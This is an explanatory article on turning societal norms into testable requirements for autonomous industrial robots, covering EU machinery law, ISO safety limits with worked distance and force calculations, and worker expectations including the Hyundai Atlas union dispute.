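# Societal norms for autonomous industrial systems and how to encode them as requirements

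## What societal norms are and why industrial machines now need them

An autonomous industrial system is a machine, vehicle or plant that works in production, logistics, transport or extraction and chooses its own actions for some period without a human command. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless trains and haul trucks, crewless ships, and plants that adjust their own processes. Most of these systems work near people, who hold them to standards of conduct. These standards are the societal norms that apply to the machine. Some are in statutes, others are in workplace agreements, and many are unwritten. Anyone who builds or evaluates such a system has to find these norms and turn them into requirements precise enough to test.

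The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. It adds that autonomy can be graded by the quality of the decisions and the independence from people. A gate that opens when a lorry breaks a light beam ranks low, while a robot that picks its own route and next job ranks higher. Robots of the second kind already work outside the laboratory. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, cites company reports that the two-legged robot Digit works commercially in logistics facilities and that the robot Moxi has made more than 1.25 million hospital deliveries.

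### A parts robot in a shared hall

As an invented example, a mobile robot with an arm brings parts to assembly workers in a factory hall. It shares the floor with the workers and drives at up to 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. It sets parts down at the benches with its arm and navigates with cameras that are good enough to identify people. Its software sets the order of deliveries and so determines who waits. In ISO's vocabulary, the arm counts as an industrial robot even though it is mounted on a mobile base, and a draft ISO revision calls the whole combination a mobile manipulator.

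Norms apply to each of these features. Speed raises questions of safety, and the delivery order raises questions of fairness between benches. The cameras raise privacy questions even before anyone has misused them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a care robot, and it holds equally for a factory.

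### Value, norm, expectation and requirement

A value is something that people hold to be worth protecting, such as safety, privacy or dignity. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, warns that what people find important can differ from what has moral worth. For example, some people care about treating others differently by race or gender, but that does not make discrimination valuable. He also considers values too general to guide a design directly. Designers have to translate them into norms for a given context, and the norms into design requirements.

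A norm is a standard of conduct that a group holds its members, and now its machines, to. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conference paper that draws on psychology and robotics, gives a working definition with two conditions. Enough people in a community must follow an instruction to act, or not to act, in a given context, and they must also demand that others follow it. Queuing for coffee is a norm, while putting milk in it is only a common preference because nobody demands it. Norms depend heavily on context: when the researchers asked people which norms apply in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. Agreement also fell quickly, from 94% of people for the most widely shared norm to 21% for the eighth. These results are preliminary and come from everyday life, so agreement in a factory may well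 be higher or lower.

An expectation is a belief about conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. Workers may expect a robot to come down the left aisle because it always has, but not mind if it takes the right one. An engineer who doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of expectation will encode habits as requirements. People can also misjudge what others think. In one study described in the encyclopedia, every landlord interviewed was willing to let to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of their peers would be.

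A requirement, finally, is a statement of what a system must do or must not do, precise enough to test. For the parts robot, the privacy of the assembly workers could run through all four like this:

| | The robot's cameras |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy at work |
| Norm | In this hall, nobody records what an individual worker does without that worker's consent |
| Expectation | The workers believe that the robot keeps no record of them individually, and that their colleagues would object if it did |
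| Requirement | The robot shall blur every face before it stores an image, and shall delete every stored image within 24 hours |

A tester can check the last row, but not the first, by opening the robot's storage. The requirement also depends on which conception of privacy the designers choose. Van de Poel finds at least three in the literature, and they lead to different designs. If privacy means secrecy, the robot should collect as little as it can, which is roughly what blurring and deletion achieve. If it means control, each worker needs a way to decide what to share and to change that decision later. If it means contextual integrity, where information flows only where people find it fitting, then images might go to the maintenance technician but not to the shift manager. Van de Poel's own example is a health app, but the same reasoning applies here. It also works in reverse. When nobody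 remembers the purpose of an old requirement, an engineer can ask what it is for and so recover the norm and the value behind it.

Norms are obligations, prohibitions or permissions. The parts robot might be obliged to stop when a person steps into its path, prohibited from parking in front of a fire door, and permitted to use the pedestrian aisle when it is empty. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines each kind of breach in logic. A system violates an obligation if the triggering condition holds and its knowledge base, the store of facts in its software, does not establish that the required act took place. It violates a prohibition if the knowledge base establishes that the forbidden act took place. The machine's own records will therefore never show a violation if its sensors missed the forbidden act. The robot cannot breach a permission, but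 a permission can create an exception that cancels an obligation.

Norms also differ in strength, from conduct that people frown upon to conduct that they forbid outright. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* represents strength as a number from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 meaning optional. Ability alone never implies permission, weak or strong. *ARC* traces much of the present trouble with deployed robots to confusion between the two, with buyers taking a manufacturer's demonstration that a robot can do a task as proof that it should.

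### Where the norms come from

Sorting norms for industrial machines by origin is useful because the origin determines who can change a norm and what happens after a breach.

Legislatures make and amend **law**, and courts and authorities apply it. Breaking the law carries the heaviest consequences of any societal norm. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the machinery law that applies from January 2027, authorities can have a product withdrawn or recalled, and member states may set criminal penalties for serious infringements.

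Committees of experts from national standards bodies write technical standards and replace them from time to time; the 2021 robotics vocabulary, for example, replaced a 2012 edition. Standards are voluntary, so departing from one carries no penalty in itself, but in Europe they are closely tied to the law. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, the technical detail behind the machinery rules comes mainly from harmonised standards. A manufacturer that follows these European standards is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. For some listed categories of machinery, a manufacturer that departs from them must have an outside body assess its product instead of doing so itself.

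**Negotiated agreements.** An employer and a union or works council may agree on what a robot's cameras can store, or on how delivery times may count in a worker's appraisal. Only the parties can change such an agreement, by renegotiating it. A breach can lead to a grievance, arbitration or a labour court, depending on the country. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (Tan and Hoffmann, 2026), by two researchers at the automation company ABB, reports that workers and their councils fear surveillance and replacement by machines, so agreements will probably cover these subjects.

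**Professional custom.** Good fitters pass tools handle first and do not interrupt a colleague who is tightening a bolt. Professional bodies write some of this custom into codes of conduct, which they can revise and sometimes enforce through disciplinary action. The rest changes only as practice changes. A person who ignores it loses standing in the trade, and workers will probably cooperate less with a robot that ignores it.

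**Public moral expectation.** No one has the authority to amend a public moral expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the argument that there is no simple way to deliberately change a social norm, unlike a law or an institutional rule. A breach brings criticism, refusal to work with the machine, or pressure for new law. Sometimes it has no visible consequence, but this does not mean there was no norm, because on the definition above, sanctions often follow a violation but are not part of what makes something a norm.

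The same conduct can fall under several of these headings. Blurring faces, for example, may be required by data-protection law, a works agreement and common decency, and the other two still apply if the agreement lapses. Whatever the source of the norm, people and companies bear the consequences of a violation, since a robot cannot pay a fine. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) treats machines as tools and concludes that a person may require a machine to violate a norm if they understand that a violation will occur and assume liability for it. This seems workable for factory-floor customs but is much less convincing for law, because accepting liability does not make an unlawful act lawful.

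Unwritten norms are particularly difficult to handle because no work order mentions them. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, tests this case. In each scenario, the agent can reach an ordinary goal through actions that comply with a norm or through actions that violate it. The instruction omits the norm, but the evidence that makes it relevant is visible in the scene. The benchmark scores the goal and the norm separately. If a factory counts only completed deliveries, its robot could break a norm on every trip without affecting the figures.

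### Three reasons why autonomous systems must meet societal norms

Designers have long relied on guards, interlocks and speed limits to make ordinary machines safe. Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021), in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, argue that autonomous systems need more. A "cyber-physical human system" is the machinery, its software and the people around it, taken as one system. They define such a system as behaving ethically if it decides and acts according to the ethical expectations of all the stakeholders its activities involve or affect. They propose an "ethical controller" to achieve this, and cite decision autonomy, unpredictable surroundings and public acceptance as reasons for the effort.

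Decision autonomy means that the system has some freedom over what it decides and how. It uses that freedom while interacting, and sometimes negotiating, with other machines and people, which makes the behaviour of the whole hard to predict. Ethical questions can arise without anyone having considered them. If the parts robot's software minimises total driving distance, for example, the bench in the far corner may always get its parts last, and the worker there may miss a bonus, even though no programmer wrote a rule against that worker. Trentesaux and Karnouskos add that a system can behave badly overall even when every component behaves well, so somebody has to observe and judge the system as a whole.

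Designers also cannot list in advance every situation that a system will meet. Machine learning helps a system adapt to unexpected situations but makes its behaviour harder to predict, as Leitão and Karnouskos (2022) acknowledge in *The emergence of ethics engineering in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. They give the example of a self-driving vehicle that keeps to the speed limit at first but later learns to speed from other drivers. More recent work treats this problem as unsolved. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports that several authors insist safety must hold despite variable human behaviour and uncertain sensing. It also notes that the obvious remedy, stopping the robot whenever it is uncertain, reduces productivity.

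Trentesaux and Karnouskos expect society to treat autonomous systems with suspicion until the benefits are tangible, and they think even a minor misjudged decision could stigmatize such systems. The evidence for this is mostly professional experience. Tan and Hoffmann write that plant operators and maintenance technicians will turn off a software system the first time it produces false output they cannot explain. According to Leitão and Karnouskos, people judge failures by AI systems more harshly than failures by human colleagues, and industrial stakeholders usually prefer strict control to autonomy. The risk of rejection is a good commercial reason to take norms seriously, but acceptance is a weaker guide to what the norms are, because people can accept a machine out of ignorance. Workers who do not know that the cameras could identify them, for example, may be content with the robot.

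### Nine desirable behaviours and the watching they require

Trentesaux and Karnouskos give nine examples of ethical behaviours that an industrial system could have. Each behaviour determines what the system would need to observe.

| Behaviour | What the system has to observe |
|---|---|
| Alert managers if a person lies motionless on the floor, ask people nearby to help, and gather data for the medics | People's posture and position |
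| Alert managers if a person's body temperature exceeds 39 °C | Health data |
| Adapt the cooperation of a robot to a tired operator, and inform managers | Signs of fatigue |
| Advise people on the best escape route in an emergency | Everyone's position |
| Guide firefighters to wounded people | Position and condition of the injured |
| Alert an operator if equipment misbehaves and may hurt workers, and halt it in a safe mode | Mainly the equipment |
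| Inform a team leader when a worker makes too many non-ergonomic movements | One worker's posture over time |
| Keep temperature and noise within well-being limits | The room |
| Inform the security guard if two or more workers shout, run or fight | Voices and movements |

Only temperature and noise control can work without monitoring people at all, and halting faulty equipment needs almost no such monitoring. Five of the nine also send information about particular workers to a manager, team leader or guard. The paper calls this a "paradoxical situation" because the system needs detailed monitoring to act ethically, but that monitoring puts other ethical goods at risk. It calls for privacy-preserving methods but does not pursue the issue further.

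The report of bad posture could spare a worker a back injury, but the same record could show the team leader who works slowly. Reporting body temperature is even harder to defend. Van de Poel illustrates contextual integrity by noting that most people think it appropriate to share medical data with their doctor but not with their employer, and an alert to managers gives that data to the employer. Part of the problem is who receives the data. A system that warned only the worker about bad posture would keep most of the benefit and remove one obvious abuse, though it would still have to monitor the worker.

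Choosing not to monitor people can also harm them. Trentesaux and Karnouskos describe a plant on fire whose control system only sounds the alarm, although indoor positioning could have guided people out. They ask whether designers may ethically leave such technology unused, and answer that designers should have to justify the decision either way. That is a sensible rule for the parts robot, whose cameras pass every bench many times a shift and could spot a collapsed worker. The nine behaviours are not a full list of norms, however. They include nothing that a machine should refrain from doing, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos say that they typically illustrate altruism, one dimension of machine ethics alongside others such as privacy, politeness and accountability.

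### The steps of the work

Calinescu and colleagues set out a five-stage process that leads from norms to a verified system. A problem at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one, and a failure that they cannot repair means that the system should not go into service. They illustrate the process on a home-care robot, so its use in a factory is an extension. With the collection of norms and their later revision spelled out, the work on an industrial system runs as follows:

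1. List what the machine can sense and do.
2. Find the legal duties and standards that apply, and find out what workers and the public expect.
3. Establish how these norms change with the industry, the site and the culture.
4. Derive requirements together with the people affected.
5. Write the requirements as formal rules and check them for conflicts and gaps.
6. Settle what the machine does when rules conflict or none applies.
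7. Build the rules into the machine.
8. Test whether it complies, and revise the rules when the norms change.

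## Finding the legal duties and turning them into measurable limits

A list of norms for a machine usually starts with the law, because legal duties apply whether or not the people in the hall agree with them. For the parts robot, the main source of duties in the European Union is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Robots placed on the market under the Directive before that date can stay on sale, but later ones have to meet the new rules at once. The Regulation mostly states objectives, such as preventing dangerous contact with moving parts, so an engineer has to identify each duty and then use the technical standards to find a numerical limit for it.

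### Listing the duties for the parts robot

The European Union places most of the duties on the manufacturer, and a factory can become one without intending to. A company that builds a robot for its own use counts as the robot's manufacturer. So does a company that makes a "substantial modification" to one. This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee and that raises the risk enough to require new protective measures. If the factory fitted a longer arm to the parts robot and then had to add a scanner and rework the safety controls, it would take over the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affected.

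The next step is to check whether the Regulation applies to the system. It excludes aircraft, most road vehicles and seagoing ships. The International Maritime Organization has a separate code for autonomous ships. The Regulation covers the parts robot as "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that can perform all their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement.

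The manufacturer then carries out a risk assessment to determine which requirements apply, since most bind only where the matching hazard exists. The assessment covers the intended use and any readily predictable misuse, such as a worker riding on the robot. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates how severe and how probable the harm is. Where the risk needs reducing, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to first try to design the hazard out, for example with a lighter arm, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and training.

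For the parts robot, the assessment would lead to at least the following duties. The right-hand column gives possible requirements, and its figures are design choices for this example.

| Subject | Legal duty | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or both | The robot shall stop before it reaches a person in its path |
| Task and space | Never act beyond the defined task and movement space | The arm shall reach only over the delivery shelf of each bench |
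| Learning | Prevent hazardous changes to settings, including during learning | Learning software shall have no write access to speed and distance limits |
| Records | Record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year | Every protective stop shall leave a record of time, speed and sensor reading |
| Supervision | Do not operate while the remote supervisory function is inactive | The robot shall stop within 2 seconds of losing the supervisor's terminal |
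| Planned actions | Tell operators comprehensibly what the machine will do and why | The robot shall signal each turn at least 2 seconds in advance |
| Work rate | Avoid a work rate that the machine determines | A worker shall be able to postpone a delivery with one button |
| Stress | Adapt the prevention of psychological stress to the way people and the machine share the space | No obvious figure |

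Some of these duties are nearly requirements already. A tester can check whether the records go back one year and whether the robot stops when the supervisor's terminal fails. The duty about stress is closer to a value, and a limit can't be calculated from it. The Regulation also allows for cases where the state of the art may not let a manufacturer meet every objective, but the design must then come as close as possible. A manufacturer who relies on this exception will need good evidence of what the state of the art is.

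The list is also incomplete because other laws apply to the same robot. Data protection law covers the images from its cameras, workplace safety law binds the employer who puts it into service, and separate rules apply to AI that manages workers.

### Self-evolving behaviour and third-party assessment

Before selling a machine in the EU, the manufacturer must show that the machine meets the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most machinery the manufacturer does this itself, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. For some categories it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Depending on the procedure, the notified body examines a sample of the machine type, approves the manufacturer's whole quality system, or checks each unit.

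Annex I of the Regulation lists the special categories in two parts. A notified body must always assess products in Part A. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in, although for machinery the requirement covers only those systems. Products in Part B, which include devices that detect people, need this assessment only if they do not follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements.

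Whether Part A applies depends on the parts robot's design. If a conventional laser scanner triggers the protective stop and the cameras only help the robot to find its way, the robot as a whole needs no notified body, and the scanner's supplier deals with Part B. If the robot relies on a learning system to recognise people through the cameras and stop for them, Part A applies to that system. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety functions, which seems reasonable while methods for verifying learned behaviour are immature. But it could also discourage them from using a camera system that would recognise a crouching worker better than the scanner does.

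The word "self-evolving" is open to dispute because many neural networks learn before delivery and do not change afterwards. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the provision broadly in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) and expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need a notified body. A manufacturer could argue that a frozen network does not evolve. The broad reading is safer for planning, because a manufacturer who wrongly chose self-assessment would have to correct, withdraw or recall robots already sold.

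For systems that keep learning, the risk assessment must include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of their behaviour. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in advance. For example, the robot can learn a faster route to bench 12, but it must not learn to use a shorter stopping distance, even if a shorter one usually works.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

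Annex I of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists product laws in two sections. If a product comes under a law in Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly, together with the product law. If the product law is in Section B, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU has to write the requirements into the product law instead. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the product has to undergo third-party assessment.

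The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It obliges the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

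Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers a double assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, gives the example of a manufacturer who would have assessed an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Under a single law, the manufacturer should need only one assessment. Parliament backed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

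This argument is weaker than it appears because the AI Act already has manufacturers of Section A products follow the product law's assessment procedure and include the AI requirements in it. It also lets them combine the risk management and quality systems that the two laws require. The move mainly offers a single text to read and, eventually, a single set of standards. That would save a small robot maker work, but less than removing a whole second assessment would.

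The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) illustrated the workers' safety objection in Social Europe with a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. In the ETUC's view, the Omnibus replaced clear, directly applicable duties with a promise that the Commission will carry them over, and nobody yet knows how completely it will do so. Until it does, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, but the ETUC points out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

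The objection needs qualifying on timing, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. Keeping machinery in Section A would therefore not have protected forklift drivers any earlier under the final text. It would, however, have protected them even if the Commission were late or left something out, because the AI Act's duties would have taken effect automatically on that date, whereas a delegated act protects nobody until the Commission adopts it.

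The ETUC also says that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is largely true of data quality and bias, but the Regulation does require the one-year record of safety-related decisions, which would help explain the forklift's failure. The record's only purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see it. A works council that wants access to the parts robot's record would have to negotiate for it. A buyer who does not want to wait until 2028 could write the AI Act's requirements into the purchase contract.

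The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". AI used only for user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The parts robot's person detector is still a safety component, but the software that orders its deliveries probably is not.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

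Great Britain still applies its Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008. According to Gowling WLG, the government decided in February 2026 to keep accepting CE-marked machinery and to update the 2008 Regulations with measures similar to the EU's. It planned to implement the EU Regulation itself in Northern Ireland by October 2026. The government also designates Britain's own counterparts to harmonised standards by publishing references to them, as in the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0132/26* (2026). A manufacturer who meets the EU rules should therefore have little extra to do in Britain.

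The United States puts more of the burden on employers. No federal agency approves industrial robots before sale, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots. OSHA relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The technical detail is in national standards. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American version of ISO 10218, and R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, so both are relevant to the parts robot. Although these standards are voluntary, inspectors can use them as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

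### From the duty not to injure people to ISO 10218

The duty not to injure people shows how a legal duty becomes measurable limits. The Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent contact with moving parts that could lead to accidents, and to adapt this protection to whether people merely share a space with the machine or interact with it. It doesn't specify distances, speeds or forces. For industrial robots, these values come from ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an incomplete machine because it has no gripper or task yet, and Part 2 covers the finished application.

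Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO robotics committee, writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Part 2 of the 2025 edition now runs to more than 250 pages. An annex lists almost all conceivable safety functions of a robot application and assigns each a default "performance level", a grade for how reliably the controls must carry it out. A protective stop, which halts the robot when a person comes too close, has level d by default, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A designer may choose a different level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

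The 2025 edition also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people. It describes three ways to do this safely. A worker can guide the robot by hand, the robot can keep its distance from people (speed and separation monitoring), or its power and force can be limited so that contact does no harm (power and force limiting). Speed and separation monitoring suits the parts robot while it drives, and power and force limiting suits its arm at the bench.

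The legal advantage of following ISO 10218 depends on the date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) made the new edition a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so a robot built to it benefits from a presumption of conformity. But this listing is under the old Directive, and the decision repeals the whole list of standards on 20 January 2027. The first list under the new Regulation had not yet appeared in April 2026, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of an EU machinery expert group. A manufacturer therefore has to check the Official Journal for a listing before signing a declaration. Without a listing, ISO 10218 remains good evidence of the state of the art, but the manufacturer has to show how each legal requirement is met. For products in Part B of Annex I, a notified body also becomes compulsory if there are no harmonised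 standards.

### How researchers obtained the pain and force limits

ISO/TS 15066 sets two kinds of limit for contact between a robot and a person, and they rest on different evidence. The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a flat metal surface, 1.4 centimetres square with rounded edges, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. Most of the people tested therefore began to feel pain at or below the limit, so staying within it does not guarantee painless contact.

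The force limits come from a review of 188 published sources and are meant to stay below the lowest energy that could cause a minor injury such as a bruise. When the robot clamps a person against something, the limit for the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram load. When the person is free to move away, the specification doubles the limits for most of the body, but not for the skull and face. The limits are doubled because studies found that people tolerate at least twice as much in a brief impact.

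The specification warns that the pressure values come from a single study in a little-researched field, and that later research could change them. The study's subjects were a hundred healthy adults, who do not represent a workforce that includes pregnant women, people with arthritis and people on blood-thinning medication. An employer who knows that such workers are in the hall would be wise to set lower limits.

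### Keeping a distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person can reach it. In its simplest form, the formula adds up everything that can close the gap between them:

**S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z**

S is the smallest permitted distance, and S_h is how far the person walks towards the robot while it reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot travels before its brakes engage, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for an arm or other body part that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

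ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, gives two of the values, a person's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and an arm's reach of 0.85 metres. The other values depend on the robot. Suppose the parts robot needs 0.2 seconds to react, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and has a combined position error of 0.15 metres. It then takes 1 second to brake to a stop from its top speed of 2 metres per second, and 0.5 seconds from half that speed.

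| Term | Calculation | At 2 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h, person's approach | 1.6 m/s × (reaction time + braking time) | 1.92 m | 1.12 m |
| S_r, travel during reaction | speed × 0.2 s | 0.40 m | 0.20 m |
| S_s, braking distance | speed² ÷ (2 × 2 m/s²) | 1.00 m | 0.25 m |
| C, reach | fixed | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Z, position errors | fixed | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| **S, minimum distance** | sum | **4.32 m** | **2.57 m** |

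The person's approach is the largest term at either speed, and the robot can reduce it only by stopping sooner. At full speed, every tenth of a second of reaction time adds 36 centimetres to the distance, so a faster sensor may help more than better brakes. The calculation is cautious because it assumes that the person walks straight at the robot. It also takes the formula slightly beyond its intended use, because ISO/TS 15066 covers robot arms, while the mobile base falls under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

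Halving the speed shortens the distance by about 40%, but it also reduces deliveries. Suppose a round trip involves 120 metres of driving and 60 seconds of loading and unloading. At 2 metres per second, the trip takes 120 seconds and the robot makes 30 trips an hour. At 1 metre per second, the trip takes 180 seconds and the robot makes 20. The factory loses a third of its deliveries, so it could have to buy three robots instead of two.

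But that comparison assumes an empty hall. If the workers sit 3 metres from the robot's path, a robot at full speed has to stop for each of them, because it needs 4.32 metres. At half speed it can drive past. The sensible solution is to let the speed depend on the distance to the nearest person. If there are people along half of the route, the trip takes 150 seconds and the robot makes 24 trips an hour. The output lost to safety then depends heavily on the layout of the hall, and moving a few benches may recover more of it than any change to the software.

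### Permitting contact

Even if the robot only creeps, the reaction time, reach and position errors still require a separation of 1.32 metres. A worker taking a part from the gripper is much closer than that, so at the bench the arm has to stand still whenever someone is near or move slowly enough for contact to be acceptable.

To find that speed, ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as a mass hitting a spring. The moving mass carries an energy of ½μv², where v is the relative speed and μ, the reduced mass, combines the masses of the robot and the body part. The body part absorbs the energy as a spring of stiffness k would, and a spring compressed with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal and solving for the speed gives:

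**v = F/√(μk)**

Suppose the arm hits a worker in the chest and the worker can move away. The specification gives a force limit of 2 × 140 = 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective body mass of 40 kilograms. It defines the robot's effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. If the arm's moving parts weigh 20 kilograms and it carries a 2-kilogram load, its effective mass is 12 kilograms. The reduced mass is then (40 × 12) ÷ (40 + 12) = 9.2 kilograms, and the highest permitted speed is 280 ÷ √(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.58 metres per second.

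This limit applies to broad, smooth contact. Umbreit notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged workpieces and tools. If the arm carries a bracket whose edge touches only half a square centimetre of the breastbone, the pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre allows a force of 120 newtons. The permitted speed falls to 0.25 metres per second, less than half the earlier figure. A robot that is safe with plastic housings can hurt people when production switches to metal brackets, so the safety assessment has to cover the parts as well as the robot.

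The formula also shows why contact with the base cannot be gentle at its normal speed. The reduced mass can never exceed the person's 40 kilograms, however heavy the robot is, so the lowest possible limit for a blunt blow to the chest is 0.28 metres per second. The base normally drives seven times faster than that. It could also knock someone over or run over a foot, and the spring model doesn't cover these hazards.

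If the arm can trap a hand against the bench, the formula no longer applies, because the motors keep pushing after the impact. The engineer has to measure the force and pressure on the real robot. The duty not to injure people could then lead to a requirement like this: "While a person is within the arm's reach, the arm shall move no faster than 0.25 metres per second and shall press on a trapped hand with no more than 140 newtons." A tester with a force gauge can check that in an afternoon.

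### What the limits leave out

The formulas represent a worker as a walking speed, a mass and a spring. A robot can satisfy both and still frighten people, for instance by coming up from behind and stopping 2.57 metres away. The Regulation mentions psychological stress, but the distance and force limits don't account for it. They also treat every contact separately, so an arm that brushes the same worker's shoulder forty times a shift may stay within the limits each time, though few people would consider that a dignified way to work.

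Even the legal protection against stress may not cover an assembly worker in this hall who only receives parts from the robot. The ergonomic duties, including those on work rate and on announcing planned actions, protect the "operator", which the Regulation defines as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine.

Machinery law is less suited to dealing with fairness. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights network EDRi argues that AI in machinery can affect the pace of work, the allocation of tasks, monitoring and workers' ability to challenge decisions, and that machinery law was not designed for the full range of these effects. EDRi fears that the effects become harder to capture when a company describes the software as optimisation. The parts robot's delivery software fits this description well. The safety rules can even add to the unfairness,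 because a robot that slows down near people will take longest to reach the most crowded benches. If bonuses depend on output, the workers there earn less because of a distance limit meant to protect them.

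## Finding out what workers and the public expect

People who work beside a robot expect things of it, and of the company that runs it, that no safety standard contains. Engineers cannot calculate these expectations as they would a stopping distance, but they can find evidence of them in union demands, grievance files, labour contracts and laws that followed complaints. They can also ask the workers, for example in structured workshops.

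At least six such expectations apply to the parts robot. Workers want to give their consent before it enters the hall and to have a say in later changes, such as a software update that reorders the deliveries. They want to keep their jobs. They expect a pace of work that leaves time for a break, and they expect managers not to use the cameras to rate them. If the robot injures someone, they expect a person or a company to answer for it instead of blaming the software. The public shares this last expectation, since the robot could also injure visitors who have no vote on it, such as a lorry driver crossing the hall to get a signature.

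A strike demand is better evidence of a norm than a survey of workers' fears, because strikers lose wages. But it is also a bargaining position, and workers may settle for much less.

### The dispute over Atlas at Hyundai

Both points apply to the dispute at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker. In early January 2026, its parent group presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by the group's subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced that Atlas would work at its plant in the US state of Georgia by 2028. The robot would start by putting parts in the order the line needs them, which is close to the parts robot's job.

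On 22 January the union responded that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites without an agreement" with management (*Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, The Korea Times, 2026). Its main reason was cost. According to Lee's *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines* (2026), the union calculated that three workers covering one post around the clock cost 300 million won a year (about $204,000), while a robot needs only maintenance after purchase. The Korea Herald cites industry estimates of 200 million won for an Atlas and 14 million won a year for its upkeep. On those figures, a robot that replaced all three workers would pay for itself in about eight months. The union also accused Hyundai of moving production from Korea to Georgia.

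Hyundai answered that robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous work that people avoid. Its vice chairman, Jang Jaehoon, said that they would also create new jobs (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). Management later stressed that it needed the technology to stay competitive, and it had reason to be concerned. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that operating profit fell by 30.8% in the first quarter after new US tariffs, while Chinese rivals were growing quickly in electric cars.

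The two sets of reasons are compatible, because a robot that lifts heavy parts reduces the strain on a worker's back and also removes a reason to employ that worker. The sides disagreed more about timing and control. One industrial engineer told The Korea Herald that replacing skilled workers at scale would probably take decades. But Boston Dynamics aims to have Atlas assembling parts by 2030, so the union had good reason to negotiate early.

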